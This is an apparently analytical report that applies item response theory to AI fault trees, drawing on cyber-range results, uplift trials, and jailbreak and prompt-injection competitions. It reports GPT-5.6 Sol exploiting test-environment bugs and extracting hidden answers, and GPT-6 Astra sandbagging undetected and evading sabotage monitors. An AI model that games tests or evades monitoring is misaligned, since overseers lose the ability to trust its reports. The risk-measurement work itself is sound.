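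Suppose an agent attempts three tasks with difficulties −1, 0 and 1. It passes the first two and fails the third. The analyst can calculate the probability of this result for any value of the agent's ability, θ. If θ is 0, the probability is 0.73 × 0.5 × 0.73, or 0.27. It rises to 0.33 at θ = 0.8 and falls to 0.23 at θ = 2. The analyst estimates θ as 0.8, the value that makes the result most likely. Three tasks are weak evidence, since the result would be only about 30 per cent less likely at θ = 2 than at θ = 0.8.

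Usually the analyst doesn't know the difficulties either and has to estimate them together with the abilities. Adding the same number to every θ and every b changes none of the predictions, so the analyst also has to choose where to put zero on the scale. *AUDITA* (2026), a test of answering questions about audio, sets the average ability to zero.

A task that every agent fails has no finite estimate of its difficulty, b, because a higher b always fits the results better. Analysts can get a finite estimate by adding a prior, an assumption that pulls estimates towards the centre, but that estimate then depends on the prior. An attack step that no current model can do would have the same problem.

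### Discrimination

The Rasch model assumes that every task responds equally sharply to ability. The two-parameter model drops this assumption:

P(pass) = 1 / (1 + exp(−a(θ − b))).

The new parameter a, called discrimination, measures how well a task separates weak agents from strong ones. For an event in a fault tree, a is the capability slope, the rate at which the event's log-odds change as capability rises.

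The item response curve has almost the same shape as a seismic fragility curve. Difficulty corresponds to median capacity, and if the discrimination a is set to 1.7/β, the two curves never differ by more than 0.01. An analyst can therefore put attack steps and safeguards on the same scale.

The extra parameter makes little difference to rankings. *Messier* (2026), which pools test results from many agent benchmarks, fits both models to the same data and finds a rank correlation of 0.99 between the two sets of ability estimates. But a fault tree needs probabilities, and the probabilities can differ a lot even when the rankings agree.

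### Local independence

The calculation for the three tasks multiplied their probabilities, which is valid only if the results are independent given θ, as the events in the fault tree must be. Psychometricians call this local independence. Fitting the model doesn't test this assumption, so the analyst has to check separately whether, among agents of equal ability, those that pass one task are more likely to pass another.

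*Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism* (2026) warns that the assumption can be more problematic for some AI benchmarks. One reason is that benchmarks often contain groups of similar tasks. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) sorts tasks into families, such as crosswords of different sizes, because results within a family are correlated, and gives less weight to each task in a large family.

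Repeated attempts at one task may also be correlated. In *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results*, METR (2026), a non-profit that tests AI models, tried a version of the model that allows for this, assuming a correlation of 0.1. At that correlation, eight attempts provide about as much information as five independent ones. An analyst who ignores the correlation will be too confident about θ.

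### METR's curve and Epoch's index

METR's best-known measure of AI capability has the same mathematical form. Kwa and colleagues timed skilled people on tasks that took between one second and 30 hours, then ran each AI agent about eight times on each task. They fitted the formula

P(pass) = σ(β × (log h − log t)),

where σ(x) stands for 1/(1 + exp(−x)), t is the time the task takes a person, and h and β belong to the agent. The value of h is the agent's time horizon, the length of task that it completes half the time. This is the two-parameter model with log h as ability, log t as difficulty and β as discrimination.

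Kwa and colleagues departed from the standard method in two ways. They took difficulty from human working time instead of inferring it from the agents' results, and they gave each agent, rather than each task, its own slope. *BRIDGE* (2026) supports the first choice. It estimates difficulty from AI results alone and finds that this difficulty rises linearly with the logarithm of human time. The second choice has less support, because when METR tested several versions on families of tasks left out of the fit, the one with a single slope for all agents predicted best.

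Kwa and colleagues found that an agent's 80 per cent horizon, the length of task it completes 80 per cent of the time, is typically four to six times shorter than its 50 per cent horizon. A factor of five implies a slope of about 0.86. With that slope, doubling an agent's 50 per cent horizon raises its chance of completing a task as long as the old horizon from 50 to about 64 per cent.

METR plots each agent's success rate against task difficulty. *Artificiality's First Exam* (2026) explains that item response theory also has a second kind of curve, which plots success against ability for a fixed task. The same formula gives both curves, but a fault tree needs the second kind because each basic event is one step that models of different ability might attempt.

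The Epoch Capabilities Index, from the research organisation Epoch AI, combines scores from many benchmarks. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, describe the model behind it:

score = σ(α × (C − D)),

where C is the AI model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty and α is the benchmark's slope. They fitted it to 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks. To fix the scale, they gave one benchmark a difficulty of 0 and a slope of 1. The published index rescales the results so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores 130 and GPT-5 scores 150, a choice that Epoch AI describes as arbitrary.

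Ho and colleagues found that capability on their scale predicts the logarithm of METR's time horizon fairly well, with an R² of 0.85 (1 would be a perfect fit).

But the index is based on average scores on whole benchmarks, whereas a fault tree needs the probability of one step. An average of 60 per cent could mean that a model has a 60 per cent chance on every task, or that it always passes 60 per cent of the tasks and always fails the rest. If an attack has five steps like these tasks, its probability of success is 0.08 in the first case. In the second, any given attack either always works or never does. An analyst can use the index to measure a model's overall capability, but also needs results on individual tasks to get p(θ).

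### Five security tasks in a row

*CWE-bench* (Gonzalez-Pumariega, Jagannath and colleagues, 2026) reports results of this kind for eleven agents on 250 security tasks. In each task, the agent gets an open-source program in which the researchers have inserted a vulnerability. The agent has to find and repair the flaw without being told what or where it is, and a repair counts only if the program still works. Each agent attempted every task four times.

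The researchers fitted a Rasch model and sorted the agents into three tiers. The last column of the table below shows the chance of passing a task of median difficulty, raised to the fifth power.

| Tier | Agents | One median task | Five median tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top | Claude Opus 5.5, Muse Wonder, Gemini 4 Argon, GPT-6 Astra | 0.77 | 0.27 |
| Middle | DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, Grok 4.7 | 0.61 | 0.085 |
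| Lower | Five others | 0.42 | 0.013 |

These are defensive tasks. The last column illustrates the arithmetic and doesn't estimate how often any attack would succeed.

If a harm needed five steps of this difficulty, independent once ability is known, a less than twofold gap per step would become a gap of about twentyfold for the whole path. If attempts were split equally among the tiers, the true probability of completing all five steps would be 0.123, while raising the average step probability of 0.60 to the fifth power would give 0.078. The error is fairly small because the steps are easy for most of the agents.

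The gap between tiers also depends on the discrimination, *a*, which the Rasch model sets to 1. The next table keeps the same abilities and median difficulty but changes *a* for all five steps.

| Discrimination | Top tier, five steps | Lower tier, five steps | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.11 | 0.021 | 5.5 |
| 1 | 0.27 | 0.013 | 21 |
| 2 | 0.65 | 0.005 | 136 |

The tiers stay in the same order throughout, so a test that only ranks agents couldn't distinguish these cases.

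Whether an agent passes also seems to depend partly on how well it suits the particular task, which the Rasch model can't represent with a single ability for each agent. Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra passed similar shares of their attempts, 67 and 64 per cent, so the Rasch model predicts similar patterns of success. But Claude Opus 5.5 had mixed results on 66 tasks, compared with 44 for GPT-6 Astra, which more often passed all four attempts at a task or none.

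### Placing a harm step on the scale

An attack step has no published difficulty. Testing the step directly may be illegal or dangerous, so an analyst may have to predict its difficulty, b, from a description of it.

In *Agent Psychometrics*, Ge, Kryvosheieva and colleagues (2026) tried this with four coding benchmarks. They estimated each task's difficulty from agents' results, then trained a simple regression to predict that difficulty from the task's description, reference solution, tests and starting code. On tasks left out of the training, the predictions beat a baseline that used only each agent's average success rate.

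Ge and colleagues measured accuracy by AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen success gets a higher predicted score than a randomly chosen failure. *Predicting Task Difficulty Without Rollouts* (Krsteski and Meyer, 2026) shows that this measure can make poor estimates of difficulty look good, because predictions can also raise their AUC by accounting for which agents are strong. In the paper's data, which cover 5,230 tasks from 17 benchmarks, assigning the same difficulty to every task still gives an AUC of 0.715. Guessing gives 0.5, and the difficulties fitted to the actual results give 0.937. The baseline that Ge and colleagues used also accounts for which agents are strong, so beating it shows that task descriptions contain some information about difficulty, though the AUC alone doesn't show how much.

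Krsteski and Meyer instead compared the predicted order of difficulty within each benchmark with the order fitted from agents' results. The rank correlation was 0.40 when the training data included tasks from the same benchmarks and 0.23 when they did not. Squaring these correlations suggests that the predictions account for about 16 and 5 per cent of the variation in rank. Attack steps are probably more like tasks from a benchmark outside the training data, so predicting their difficulty from a description is currently little better than guessing.

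Fitted difficulties can also be misleading. Krsteski and Meyer point out that a fitted difficulty may include the effects of a strict grader, an impossible task or a model's familiarity with the material. For example, a task may look easy because its solution was in the training data, in which case an analyst could infer little from it about an attack on an unfamiliar network.

An error in estimated difficulty has a large effect on the results for a long path. Suppose the five steps are actually 1.2 logits harder than the median CWE-bench task. The top tier's chance per step falls from 0.77 to 0.50, and its chance of completing all five falls from 0.27 to 0.03. The ratio between the top and lower tiers' chances of completing all five grows from about 20 to about 175.

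An analyst can also place a step by how long it would take a skilled person. An expert estimates this time, and the analyst enters it into METR's formula. METR compared its researchers' estimates with measured times and concluded that 80 per cent of the estimates fall within a factor of four of a task's true length. With a slope of 0.86, a fourfold error changes the log-odds by 1.2, the same amount as in the last example.

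The answer also depends on which skilled person the expert has in mind. Kwa and colleagues found that outside contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the maintainers to fix problems in METR's own code, and that the AI results fitted the contractors' times better. If an AI's horizon equals the maintainer's time for a step, the formula gives a 50 per cent chance of success using the maintainer's time, but only 8 to 20 per cent using the contractor's.

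Errors like these probably affect all the steps in a path in the same direction. The formula uses only θ − b, so estimating every step as one logit too easy has the same effect as estimating the agent as one logit too able. A simulation should therefore draw such an error once per run and apply it to all the steps, as it does with θ.

Real attacks also differ from test tasks in ways that working time doesn't measure. Most of METR's tasks have an environment that changes only when the agent acts, and very few penalize a single mistake. On a live network, defenders react and one mistake may end the attempt. Kwa and colleagues found that AI agents do worse on "messier" tasks than on tidier ones of the same length, so working time alone may understate how hard an attack step is for them.

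### Tools, time limits and refusals

A fitted ability describes an agent as tested. To separate the model from its scaffold (the tools and instructions around it), Ge and colleagues treat ability as a sum:

P(pass) = σ(θ_model + θ_scaffold − b).

This lets an analyst predict how a model would perform with a scaffold it has never used, if both appear somewhere in the data. It can't predict the performance of an untested model.

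If an attacker's scaffold adds one logit to the ability measured in CWE-bench, the chance of completing five median steps roughly doubles for the top tier, from 0.27 to 0.59, and rises about tenfold for the lower tier, from 0.013 to 0.13. Laboratories that test with poor tools could therefore underestimate the risk by a larger factor for a weaker model than for a stronger one.

Benchmarks differ in how they treat such settings. Gonzalez-Pumariega and colleagues ran different models with different coding tools, gave every attempt one hour and counted a refusal as a failure. The abilities they estimated therefore partly reflect the models' propensity to refuse, and might be higher with more time. According to *Frontier Lag* (2026), the Epoch index takes each model's best score on a benchmark across the available settings. That score is closer to what a determined attacker might get, although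 Epoch AI notes that a highly specialised model may have a low index despite being very capable in its own field. This could apply to a model trained mainly for hacking.

### When a model outgrows the test

Tests measure ability best when tasks are neither too easy nor too hard. CWE-bench is still hard enough for the strongest agent, which would probably fail each of 66 tasks more than half the time. So is *FrontierCS 2* (2026), a benchmark of computer science research tasks, where the strongest agent can complete the median task about half the time.

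METR's tests have less room to measure stronger models. None of its tasks takes a person more than 30 hours, and METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes measurements above 16 hours as unreliable. Near that limit, the estimate depends heavily on the assumed shape of the curve. When METR changed all of Claude Opus 4.6's results on tasks shorter than 15 minutes to passes, the model's estimated horizon fell from 12 hours to 9. The extra passes made the best-fitting curve steeper, so it crossed 50 per cent at a shorter task length.

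METR's estimates at high success rates are also disputed. *METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories*, a forum post that refits the data with a Bayesian version of item response theory, claims that METR's 80 per cent horizons are wrong by a factor of ten. Such an error would matter for long paths, because five independent steps with an 80 per cent chance of success each will all succeed only about a third of the time.

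The widest uncertainty is in the horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, because the model cheated in METR's tests. METR (2026) reported in June that the model exploited bugs in the test environment more often than any public model METR had tested with its standard set-up. In one task, it extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer. METR calculated the horizon in three ways, each treating the cheating attempts differently.

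The table shows how each reading affects a fault tree with steps that would take a person eight hours. The calculations use a slope of 0.86 and treat the steps as independent once ability is known.

| Treatment of cheating | Horizon | One eight-hour step | Five steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Count as failure | 11.3 hours | 0.57 | 0.06 |
| Discard the attempt | 71 hours | 0.87 | 0.49 |
| Count as success | Over 270 hours | Over 0.95 | Over 0.79 |

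The probability for the whole path varies by a factor of at least 13, although all three figures describe the same model on the same tests. Even the first reading has a 95 per cent interval of 5 to 40 hours, which gives probabilities from 0.01 to 0.33 for five steps. The interval for the second reading runs from 13 to 11,400 hours, because discarding the attempts left no data for several of the most informative long tasks.

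METR doesn't consider any of the three figures robust. It judged from the long-term trend and from other scores that OpenAI supplied that the model was not far ahead of its rivals, which is a reason to give the highest figure less weight. But an analyst of misuse shouldn't automatically choose the lowest figure either, because breaking into a restricted system, which counts as cheating when a model does it to find the answer to a software test, may be what an attacker wants the model to do in a data theft.

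## How steeply harm steps rise with capability

Testers can estimate a capability slope directly by running the same attack with models of different ability. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that evaluates AI models, has done this with The Last Ones, a simulated company network of about 20 machines. AISI divided the attack into 32 steps, from exploring the network to taking it over completely, and estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours. The model starts with access to the network. Nobody defends the network, and there is no penalty for setting off alarms.

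AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reports that Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 completed an average of 16 steps over ten runs. Mythos Preview, a later Anthropic model, averaged 22 steps and was the first model to finish, in 3 of its 10 attempts. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that a newer version of Mythos Preview finished in 6 of 10 attempts and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 in 3 of 10. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overhyped* explains that the early version of Mythos Preview was very close to GPT-5.5 in cyber ability and the later version was much stronger.

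### What the completion rates imply about each step

Suppose the 32 steps are independent and each succeeds with probability p, so the model finishes with probability p³². To finish 30 per cent of the time, it needs p = 0.3^(1/32), or 96.3 per cent. To finish 60 per cent of the time, it needs 98.4 per cent. A gain of about two percentage points per step therefore doubles the completion rate, and few tests of single skills would detect a gain that small.

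But ten runs per model is a small sample. Three successes in ten are compatible with a true rate of about 7 to 65 per cent, and six in ten with about 26 to 88 per cent. The two versions of Mythos Preview could differ by much more or much less than they did in these runs.

The average number of completed steps can be used to check the equal-step model. If each step succeeds with probability p and a run ends at the first failure, the expected number of completed steps is p + p² + … + p³². Opus 4.6 averaged 16, which gives p = 95.3 per cent and a 22 per cent chance of completing a run. At that rate it should have completed about two of its ten runs, but it completed none. This is only weak evidence against the equal-step model, because ten failures in a row would still happen about 9 per cent of the time.

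More capable models also finished less often than expected from their averages. The table compares the equal-step model with an equally crude alternative, in which the AI model can fail only at step 17.

| Model | Average steps | Predicted, equal steps | Predicted, one hard step | Finished |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6 | 16 | 22% | 0% | 0 of 10 |
| Mythos Preview, early version | 22 | 46% | 38% | 3 of 10 |
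| Leading US models, July 2026 | 28.5 | 80% | 78% | 6 and 7 of 10 |

The 28.5 figure comes from a joint evaluation by AISI and its American counterpart, CAISI (2026). The completion rates beside it come from TechInformed's *Open weight AI model Kimi K3 completes simulated network attack* and appear to be for the same models. I placed the hard step at 17 to match Opus 4.6, so the first row doesn't test the alternative.

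The real network probably has several hard steps. According to TechInformed, the steps are "not equal units of work", and later ones need longer sequences of actions and more specialist knowledge.

Hard steps late in the attack could explain the shortfall, because a model can complete many easy steps and still have little chance of finishing. Variation between runs can't explain it. If the success rate per step varied from run to run, a model would finish more often than the equal-step model predicts from its average.

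When an attack has a bottleneck, the chance of completing it rises with capability roughly as steeply as the chance of passing the hardest step. A model that improves only at the other 31 steps will complete more steps on average without becoming much more dangerous. If it learns to pass the bottleneck, it may go from never finishing the attack to finishing often. An analyst who extrapolates from the average number of steps completed would overestimate the danger in the first case and underestimate it in the second.

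General ability doesn't fully predict where a model gets stuck. In AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, the open-weight model GLM-5.2 performed about as well as Opus 4.6 on short cyber tasks. On The Last Ones, a longer task with many steps, it kept pace with Opus 4.6 until step 11 and then stalled. AISI couldn't tell from the runs whether GLM-5.2 lacked the skill for a particular step or the ability to sustain a long plan.

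### Harder tests and newer models

In December 2026 AISI published results from a harder simulation, Zero Energy. Its network has much stronger security and no deliberately planted attack route (Help Net Security, *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range*, 2026). OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra completed all 12 of its runs, and GPT-6 Astra completed all 11 that weren't cut short (Mathur, *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation*). The older GPT-5.6 Sol never succeeded.

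Such a jump doesn't require a jump in every skill. With 32 equal steps, raising the log-odds of each step by one, from 90 to 96 per cent, raises the chance of finishing from 3 to 28 per cent. In general, if each step has slope a, the log-odds of completing n equal steps rise at the rate

a × n(1 − p) / (1 − pⁿ).

If an attack takes 32 steps and each has a 90 per cent chance of success, the log-odds that the whole attack succeeds rise 3.3 times as fast with capability as the log-odds for a single step. If each step has a 98.4 per cent chance, they rise only 1.3 times as fast. The log-odds of a long attack succeeding therefore rise fastest while it is still unlikely to succeed.

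The Zero Energy results don't give a value for the slope, because the log-odds of 0 and 100 per cent are infinite. Eleven successes in eleven runs are compatible with a true rate as low as about 76 per cent. The test was also easier than AISI intended, because a mistake in the network's set-up let the models reach protected internal services without first breaking into the outer machines. AISI had switched off the models' safeguards. The machines ran automated protection, but no security team responded to the intrusions.

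Tests where both models sometimes succeed are more useful for estimating slopes. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, by Irregular, a company that tests AI models for security risks, compares GPT-6 Astra with GPT-5.6 Sol. FrontierCyber tests whether models can find unknown flaws in real software and hardware, and CyScenarioBench tests whether they can carry out a whole attack. The last column below is calculated from the published percentages.

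| Test | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra | Rise in log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierCyber, Easy | 14% | 63% | 2.3 |
| FrontierCyber, Medium | 15% | 30% | 0.9 |
| FrontierCyber, Hard | 17% | 39% | 1.1 |
| FrontierCyber, Elite | 0% | 0% | Unknown |
| CyScenarioBench | 27% | 59% | 1.4 |

Every row compares the same two models, so the rises can be compared without knowing how far apart the models are in capability. The largest rise is more than twice the smallest. Part of this variation may come from averaging, since a group of tasks with widely spread difficulties has a flatter average curve than any task in it. Even so, the best available evidence is against giving every attack step the same slope. The Easy and Hard labels are also a poor guide to difficulty for an AI, as GPT-5.6 Sol did slightly better on the Hard challenges.

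*How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen et al., 2026) looked for the same pattern across ten models and 71 cyber tasks. It counted a task as within a model's reach if the model solved it in at least two of five attempts. Newer models could reach more tasks and solved those within reach more reliably, and both gains were larger on harder tasks. Item response theory's curves predict this when models already solve most of the easy tasks. But on HealthBench, a test of medical reasoning, newer models were no more reliable overall on the tasks they could reach.

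The measured slope also depends on how many tokens (the units of text a model processes) the testers allow. On The Last Ones, Claude Sonnet 4.5 stopped improving well before the limit of 100 million tokens, while several stronger models were still making progress when they reached it. AISI says recent models benefit disproportionately from higher token limits. Its tests of short cyber tasks often allow only 2.5 million tokens, so they probably understate how much a well-funded attacker gains from a newer model.

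### What a model adds to a human attacker

In the tests above, the model acts alone. When a person carries out the attack with a model's advice, the analyst needs to know how much the advice raises the person's chance of success. That increase can be far smaller than one would expect from the model's own scores.

In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) tested this in a laboratory with 153 people who had little or no experience of such work. All of them could use the internet, and a randomly chosen half could also use the leading AI models of mid-2025, without the classifiers that normally block dangerous biology questions. Participants worked without guidance for eight weeks on tasks that model producing a virus from its genetic sequence, using a harmless stand-in.

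Four of the 77 people with AI (5.2 per cent) completed the three core tasks, compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6 per cent). The difference isn't statistically significant. The AI group did better on four of the five individual tasks. Its advantage came closest to significance in growing cells, where 69 per cent of the AI group succeeded, compared with 55 per cent of the other group.

The trial was too small to rule out a substantial effect. Hong and colleagues had expected 19 per cent of the internet group and 40 per cent of the AI group to complete the core tasks. At the low completion rates they saw, the trial had only about a 36 per cent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds. When they pooled all the tasks after the trial, they estimated that AI made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a 95 per cent interval from 0.74 to 2.62.

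They also divided the tasks into 22 smaller steps, and for 21 of these the completion rate was higher in the AI group. This evidence is weaker than it would be if the steps were independent. The same people attempted all of them, and anyone who reached a late step had already passed the earlier ones, so a small early lead could carry through the rest. A statistical model that accounted for the order of the steps gave a probability of benefit of 81 to 96 per cent, depending on the task.

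The transcripts suggest why strong benchmark scores didn't translate into success. The models gave participants usable step-by-step instructions for growing cells, but in the cloning task they often gave wrong sequences and materials, and novices may not recognise such errors. People who used the models more didn't do better at growing cells, and both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model.

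The trial measures uplift at roughly one level of capability by comparing AI with no AI, so it can't show how uplift changes between a weak model and a strong one. Measuring that change would require a trial that randomly assigned people to models of different ability. This trial is also too old to establish what the models of late 2026 can do for a novice.

The materials researchers give participants can also make uplift harder to detect. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) compares novices with and without AI on computer-based work. In one virology exercise, the researchers gave participants the key published paper at the start. They think this probably narrowed the measurable gap, because AI might have helped participants find the right paper.

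The British government has made a stronger claim about laboratory work. The Department for Science, Innovation & Technology's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet* says AI systems are helping non-experts succeed at work that would previously have been out of their reach. The announcement gives no success rates, so the trial's rates are better evidence for the probabilities in a fault tree.

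In Zero Energy, AISI didn't measure how much the models could help a human carry out cyberattacks, though it noted that a person steering the model might improve the results. Experts, most of them simulated, estimated the uplift figures in SaferAI's risk models.

### Getting past safeguards

An attacker's chance of getting past a safeguard plausibly depends on the attacker's capability relative to that of the defended model. An analyst can write this as

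P(safeguard fails) = σ(a(θ_attacker − θ_defender)),

which is the two-parameter curve with the defender's strength in place of a task's difficulty. If both sides improve by the same amount, the probability stays the same. The slope is then positive when only the attacker improves and negative when only the defender does.

The evidence for this formula is thin. According to the government's announcement, the time AISI's human testers needed to find a universal jailbreak rose from minutes in one generation of models to several hours in a later one, roughly a 40-fold increase. A universal jailbreak is a general way round a model's safety rules, and the testers still found a way past every system they tested. The increase suggests that the defender's side matters, but developers may have put more work into safeguards regardless of the model's capability. The result also doesn't show how a more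 capable attacker would do against the same defence.

A 40-fold increase in time is also hard to turn into a probability, because it may stop nearly everyone who would give up after an hour but hardly anyone prepared to spend a week.

Once people have downloaded an open-weight model, the developer can't monitor use or ban users, and users can often undo the model's training to refuse. AISI found that safeguards barely impeded its own tests of such models. For these models, an analyst should set the probability that the safeguard fails close to one at every capability level. That probability then barely rises with capability, and the safeguard provides almost no protection.

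### How one flat step limits the whole attack

Some steps depend mostly on things a model can't change. An attacker may need a scarce material, a way into a locked building, or a particular employee to be at work that day. Hong and colleagues left out obtaining materials and setting up a laboratory, so one would have to multiply their completion rates by the chance of managing both.

Suppose an attack needs 32 technical steps, all equally likely to succeed, and one flat step that succeeds 5 per cent of the time with any model. From each row of the table to the next, the log-odds of success on every technical step rise by one.

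| Rise in log-odds | Each technical step | All 32 technical steps | Whole attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 90% | 3% | 0.2% |
| 1 | 96.1% | 28% | 1.4% |
| 2 | 98.5% | 62% | 3.1% |
| 3 | 99.4% | 84% | 4.2% |

However capable the model becomes, the whole attack can't succeed more than 5 per cent of the time. But the flat step doesn't slow the relative increase. The last two columns both grow about 24-fold, so risk can rise rapidly despite a low ceiling until the technical steps become nearly certain.

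Flat steps are also good places to put defences. In the earlier five-step attack, a sixth obstacle that the strong model usually overcame reduced the risk by 30 per cent. An obstacle that attackers overcame at the same average rate of 0.4, but that was equally hard with either model, would reduce it by 60 per cent.

The 5 per cent limit holds only if every route to the harm passes through the flat step. If a more capable model finds a route that doesn't need the scarce material, the analyst has to add that route under an OR gate, and the limit no longer applies to the total probability of harm. The limit also applies per attempt, so it doesn't cap the number of successes in a year.

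An event's probability can rise with capability even when test results stay flat. Neither OpenAI model solved an Elite challenge in FrontierCyber, but a later model might. Mythos Preview solved all six of AISI's longest short-form cyber tasks on every attempt, so those tasks can't measure further improvement. The cloning task in the laboratory trial showed no significant benefit from AI, partly because the models made mistakes, so better models could well change that result.

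Mistaking a steep step for a flat one can make a forecast much too low. If the 5 per cent step in the table has the same slope as the others, its probability reaches 51 per cent in the last row, and the whole attack succeeds 43 per cent of the time instead of 4.2 per cent. In the first row, the attack has a 0.2 per cent chance of success under both assumptions, so testing only today's model wouldn't reveal the mistake.

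## Safeguards that improve with capability

If a safeguard runs on an AI model and gets harder to beat as models improve, its probability of failure has a negative capability slope. Multiplying average probabilities at an AND gate can then overstate the risk instead of understating it.

Suppose, as before, that an attack step succeeds with probability 0.1 if the model is weak and 0.7 if it is strong. A safeguard that runs on the same model fails with probability 0.5 if the model is weak and 0.1 if it is strong. The model is equally likely to be weak or strong.

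| Event | Weak model | Strong model | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| The attack step succeeds | 0.1 | 0.7 | 0.4 |
| The safeguard fails | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.3 |
| Both | 0.05 | 0.07 | 0.06 |

Assuming independence now overstates the risk, because multiplying the averages gives 0.12, twice the true value of 0.06. The strong model is 0.3 above average on the attack step and 0.2 below average on the safeguard's failure, so the covariance is −0.06. The strong model is still more dangerous, with a risk of 0.07 compared with 0.05 for the other model.

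The overstatement disappears if the attack has enough steps. The next table keeps the one safeguard and adds steps like the first.

| Attack steps | Product of the averages | True probability | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.12 | 0.06 | 0.5 |
| 2 | 0.048 | 0.027 | 0.6 |
| 3 | 0.019 | 0.017 | 0.9 |
| 4 | 0.0077 | 0.0120 | 1.6 |
| 5 | 0.0031 | 0.0084 | 2.7 |

This pattern follows from the earlier formula for small probabilities, in which each pair of events multiplies the ratio by exp(sᵢsⱼ). That factor is below 1 when one event becomes more likely with capability and the other less likely. With n steps and one safeguard, n(n − 1)/2 pairs raise the ratio and n pairs lower it. If all the slopes are equally steep, the two effects cancel at three steps.

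### Diverse designs in software

Software engineers worked out the same change of sign in the 1980s. To make critical programs more reliable, they had separate teams write several versions, hoping the versions would fail independently. Eckhardt and Lee showed in 1985 that they wouldn't. As *The Effect of Testing on Reliability of Fault-Tolerant Software* explains, some inputs are harder to handle than others, so one version's failure suggests a hard input, on which the other version is also more likely to fail. The chance that both fail exceeds the product of their average failure probabilities by the variance of the failure probability across inputs. The difficulty of an input plays the same part here as capability does in an AI fault tree.

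Littlewood and Miller (1989), in *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software*, extended the model to teams that use different methods. Each method has its own failure probability for each input, so the variance becomes a covariance. The covariance is negative if the inputs that are hard for one method are easy for the other. Suppose half of all inputs are numerical and half are text. Method A fails on 10 per cent of the numerical inputs and 2 per cent of the text, and method B fails on 2 per cent of the numerical inputs and 10 per cent of the text. Two versions written with method A fail together on 0.52 per cent of inputs. One version of each fails together on 0.20 per cent, less than the 0.36 per cent expected if the versions failed independently.

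The model shows that negative dependence is possible, but not how often it occurs. *The Effect of Testing on Reliability of FaultTolerant Software* calls the model essentially conceptual because its quantities are hard to estimate. An analyst of AI harm therefore needs evidence that a safeguard improves with capability before relying on a negative covariance.

### Do more capable models resist attack better?

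The largest body of evidence comes from public competitions in which people try to make AI agents break their rules. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) describes one that the company Gray Swan AI ran and AISI sponsored. Almost 2,000 participants made about 1.8 million attempts on 22 models, and more than 60,000 of the attempts succeeded. The organisers then ran 4,700 selected attacks against 19 models.

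The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* compares the success of these attacks with each model's score on GPQA, a test of difficult science questions. The R² is 0.097, so capability accounts for about a tenth of the variation in robustness. Models with similar capability often differed widely, and GPT-4.5 was not proportionally more robust than the much smaller GPT-4o.

A later competition gave nearly the same result. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) studied attacks that plant instructions in material an agent reads, such as an email. Between 0.5 and 8.5 per cent of attempts succeeded, depending on the model. The correlation between GPQA score and attack success was −0.31, which suggests that more capable models are safer. With only 13 models, however, the true correlation could plausibly lie between about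 −0.74 and 0.29.

The pattern is clearer among one developer's models. Attacks succeeded 1.3 per cent of the time against Claude Haiku 4.5, 1.0 per cent against the more capable Sonnet 4.5 and 0.5 per cent against Opus 4.5, the most capable of the three. The log-odds of failure fall by about one from Haiku to Opus. If the three models had similar safety training, failure does decline with capability here, but three models is a very small sample.

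*INFUSE* (Nguyen, Guo and colleagues, 2026) used a different measure of capability and automated tests instead of human attackers. It found a correlation of −0.28 across 19 models.

So all three datasets show a weak trend in the same direction, but they aren't fully independent because they cover many of the same model families. Developers of capable models may also spend more on defence. AISI concludes that a safeguard's strength depends mostly on the effort and resources put into it, and the results of Nguyen and colleagues are consistent with this. On a set of cases where attacks usually worked, better safety instructions cut the attacks' success rate from 58 to 14 per cent without changing the model.

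AISI's testers needed roughly 40 times as long to find a universal jailbreak for the newer of two systems released six months apart. AISI links the progress to layers of protection that companies had added. The gains were largest for biological misuse and much smaller elsewhere, which is hard to explain by general capability.

An analyst with no measurements for a particular safeguard should probably start by assuming that its failure rate doesn't change with the defended model's capability, then try rates that rise or fall with capability. In the first example, the safeguard's average failure rate was 0.3. If it fails at that rate with either model, the risk is 0.12. If it fails more often with the strong model (0.5) than with the weak one (0.1), the risk is 0.18, three times the 0.06 for the safeguard that improves with capability.

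### GPT-6 Astra

One safeguard on a model can also improve while another weakens. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (September 2026) described GPT-6 Astra as significantly more robust than GPT-5.6 Sol to jailbreaks and planted instructions, and attributed the improvement on jailbreaks to new training techniques. But it reported that Astra's monitorability had decreased.

Monitorability here concerns the chain of thought, the text in which a model reasons before it acts. Monitors read this text for signs of misbehaviour. OpenAI found that Astra has more control than Sol over what it writes there and is less likely to include incriminating information. When testers told Astra to evade monitoring, it could underperform on purpose without being detected, and it sometimes got past OpenAI's internal monitors on sabotage tasks.

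OpenAI stresses that these findings come largely from tests that pushed the model to evade its monitors. But the system card, as quoted in the forum post *Astra is hard to monitor*, also reports a decrease in the standard evaluations. The card calls the decrease "substantial", according to the technology news site The Stack.

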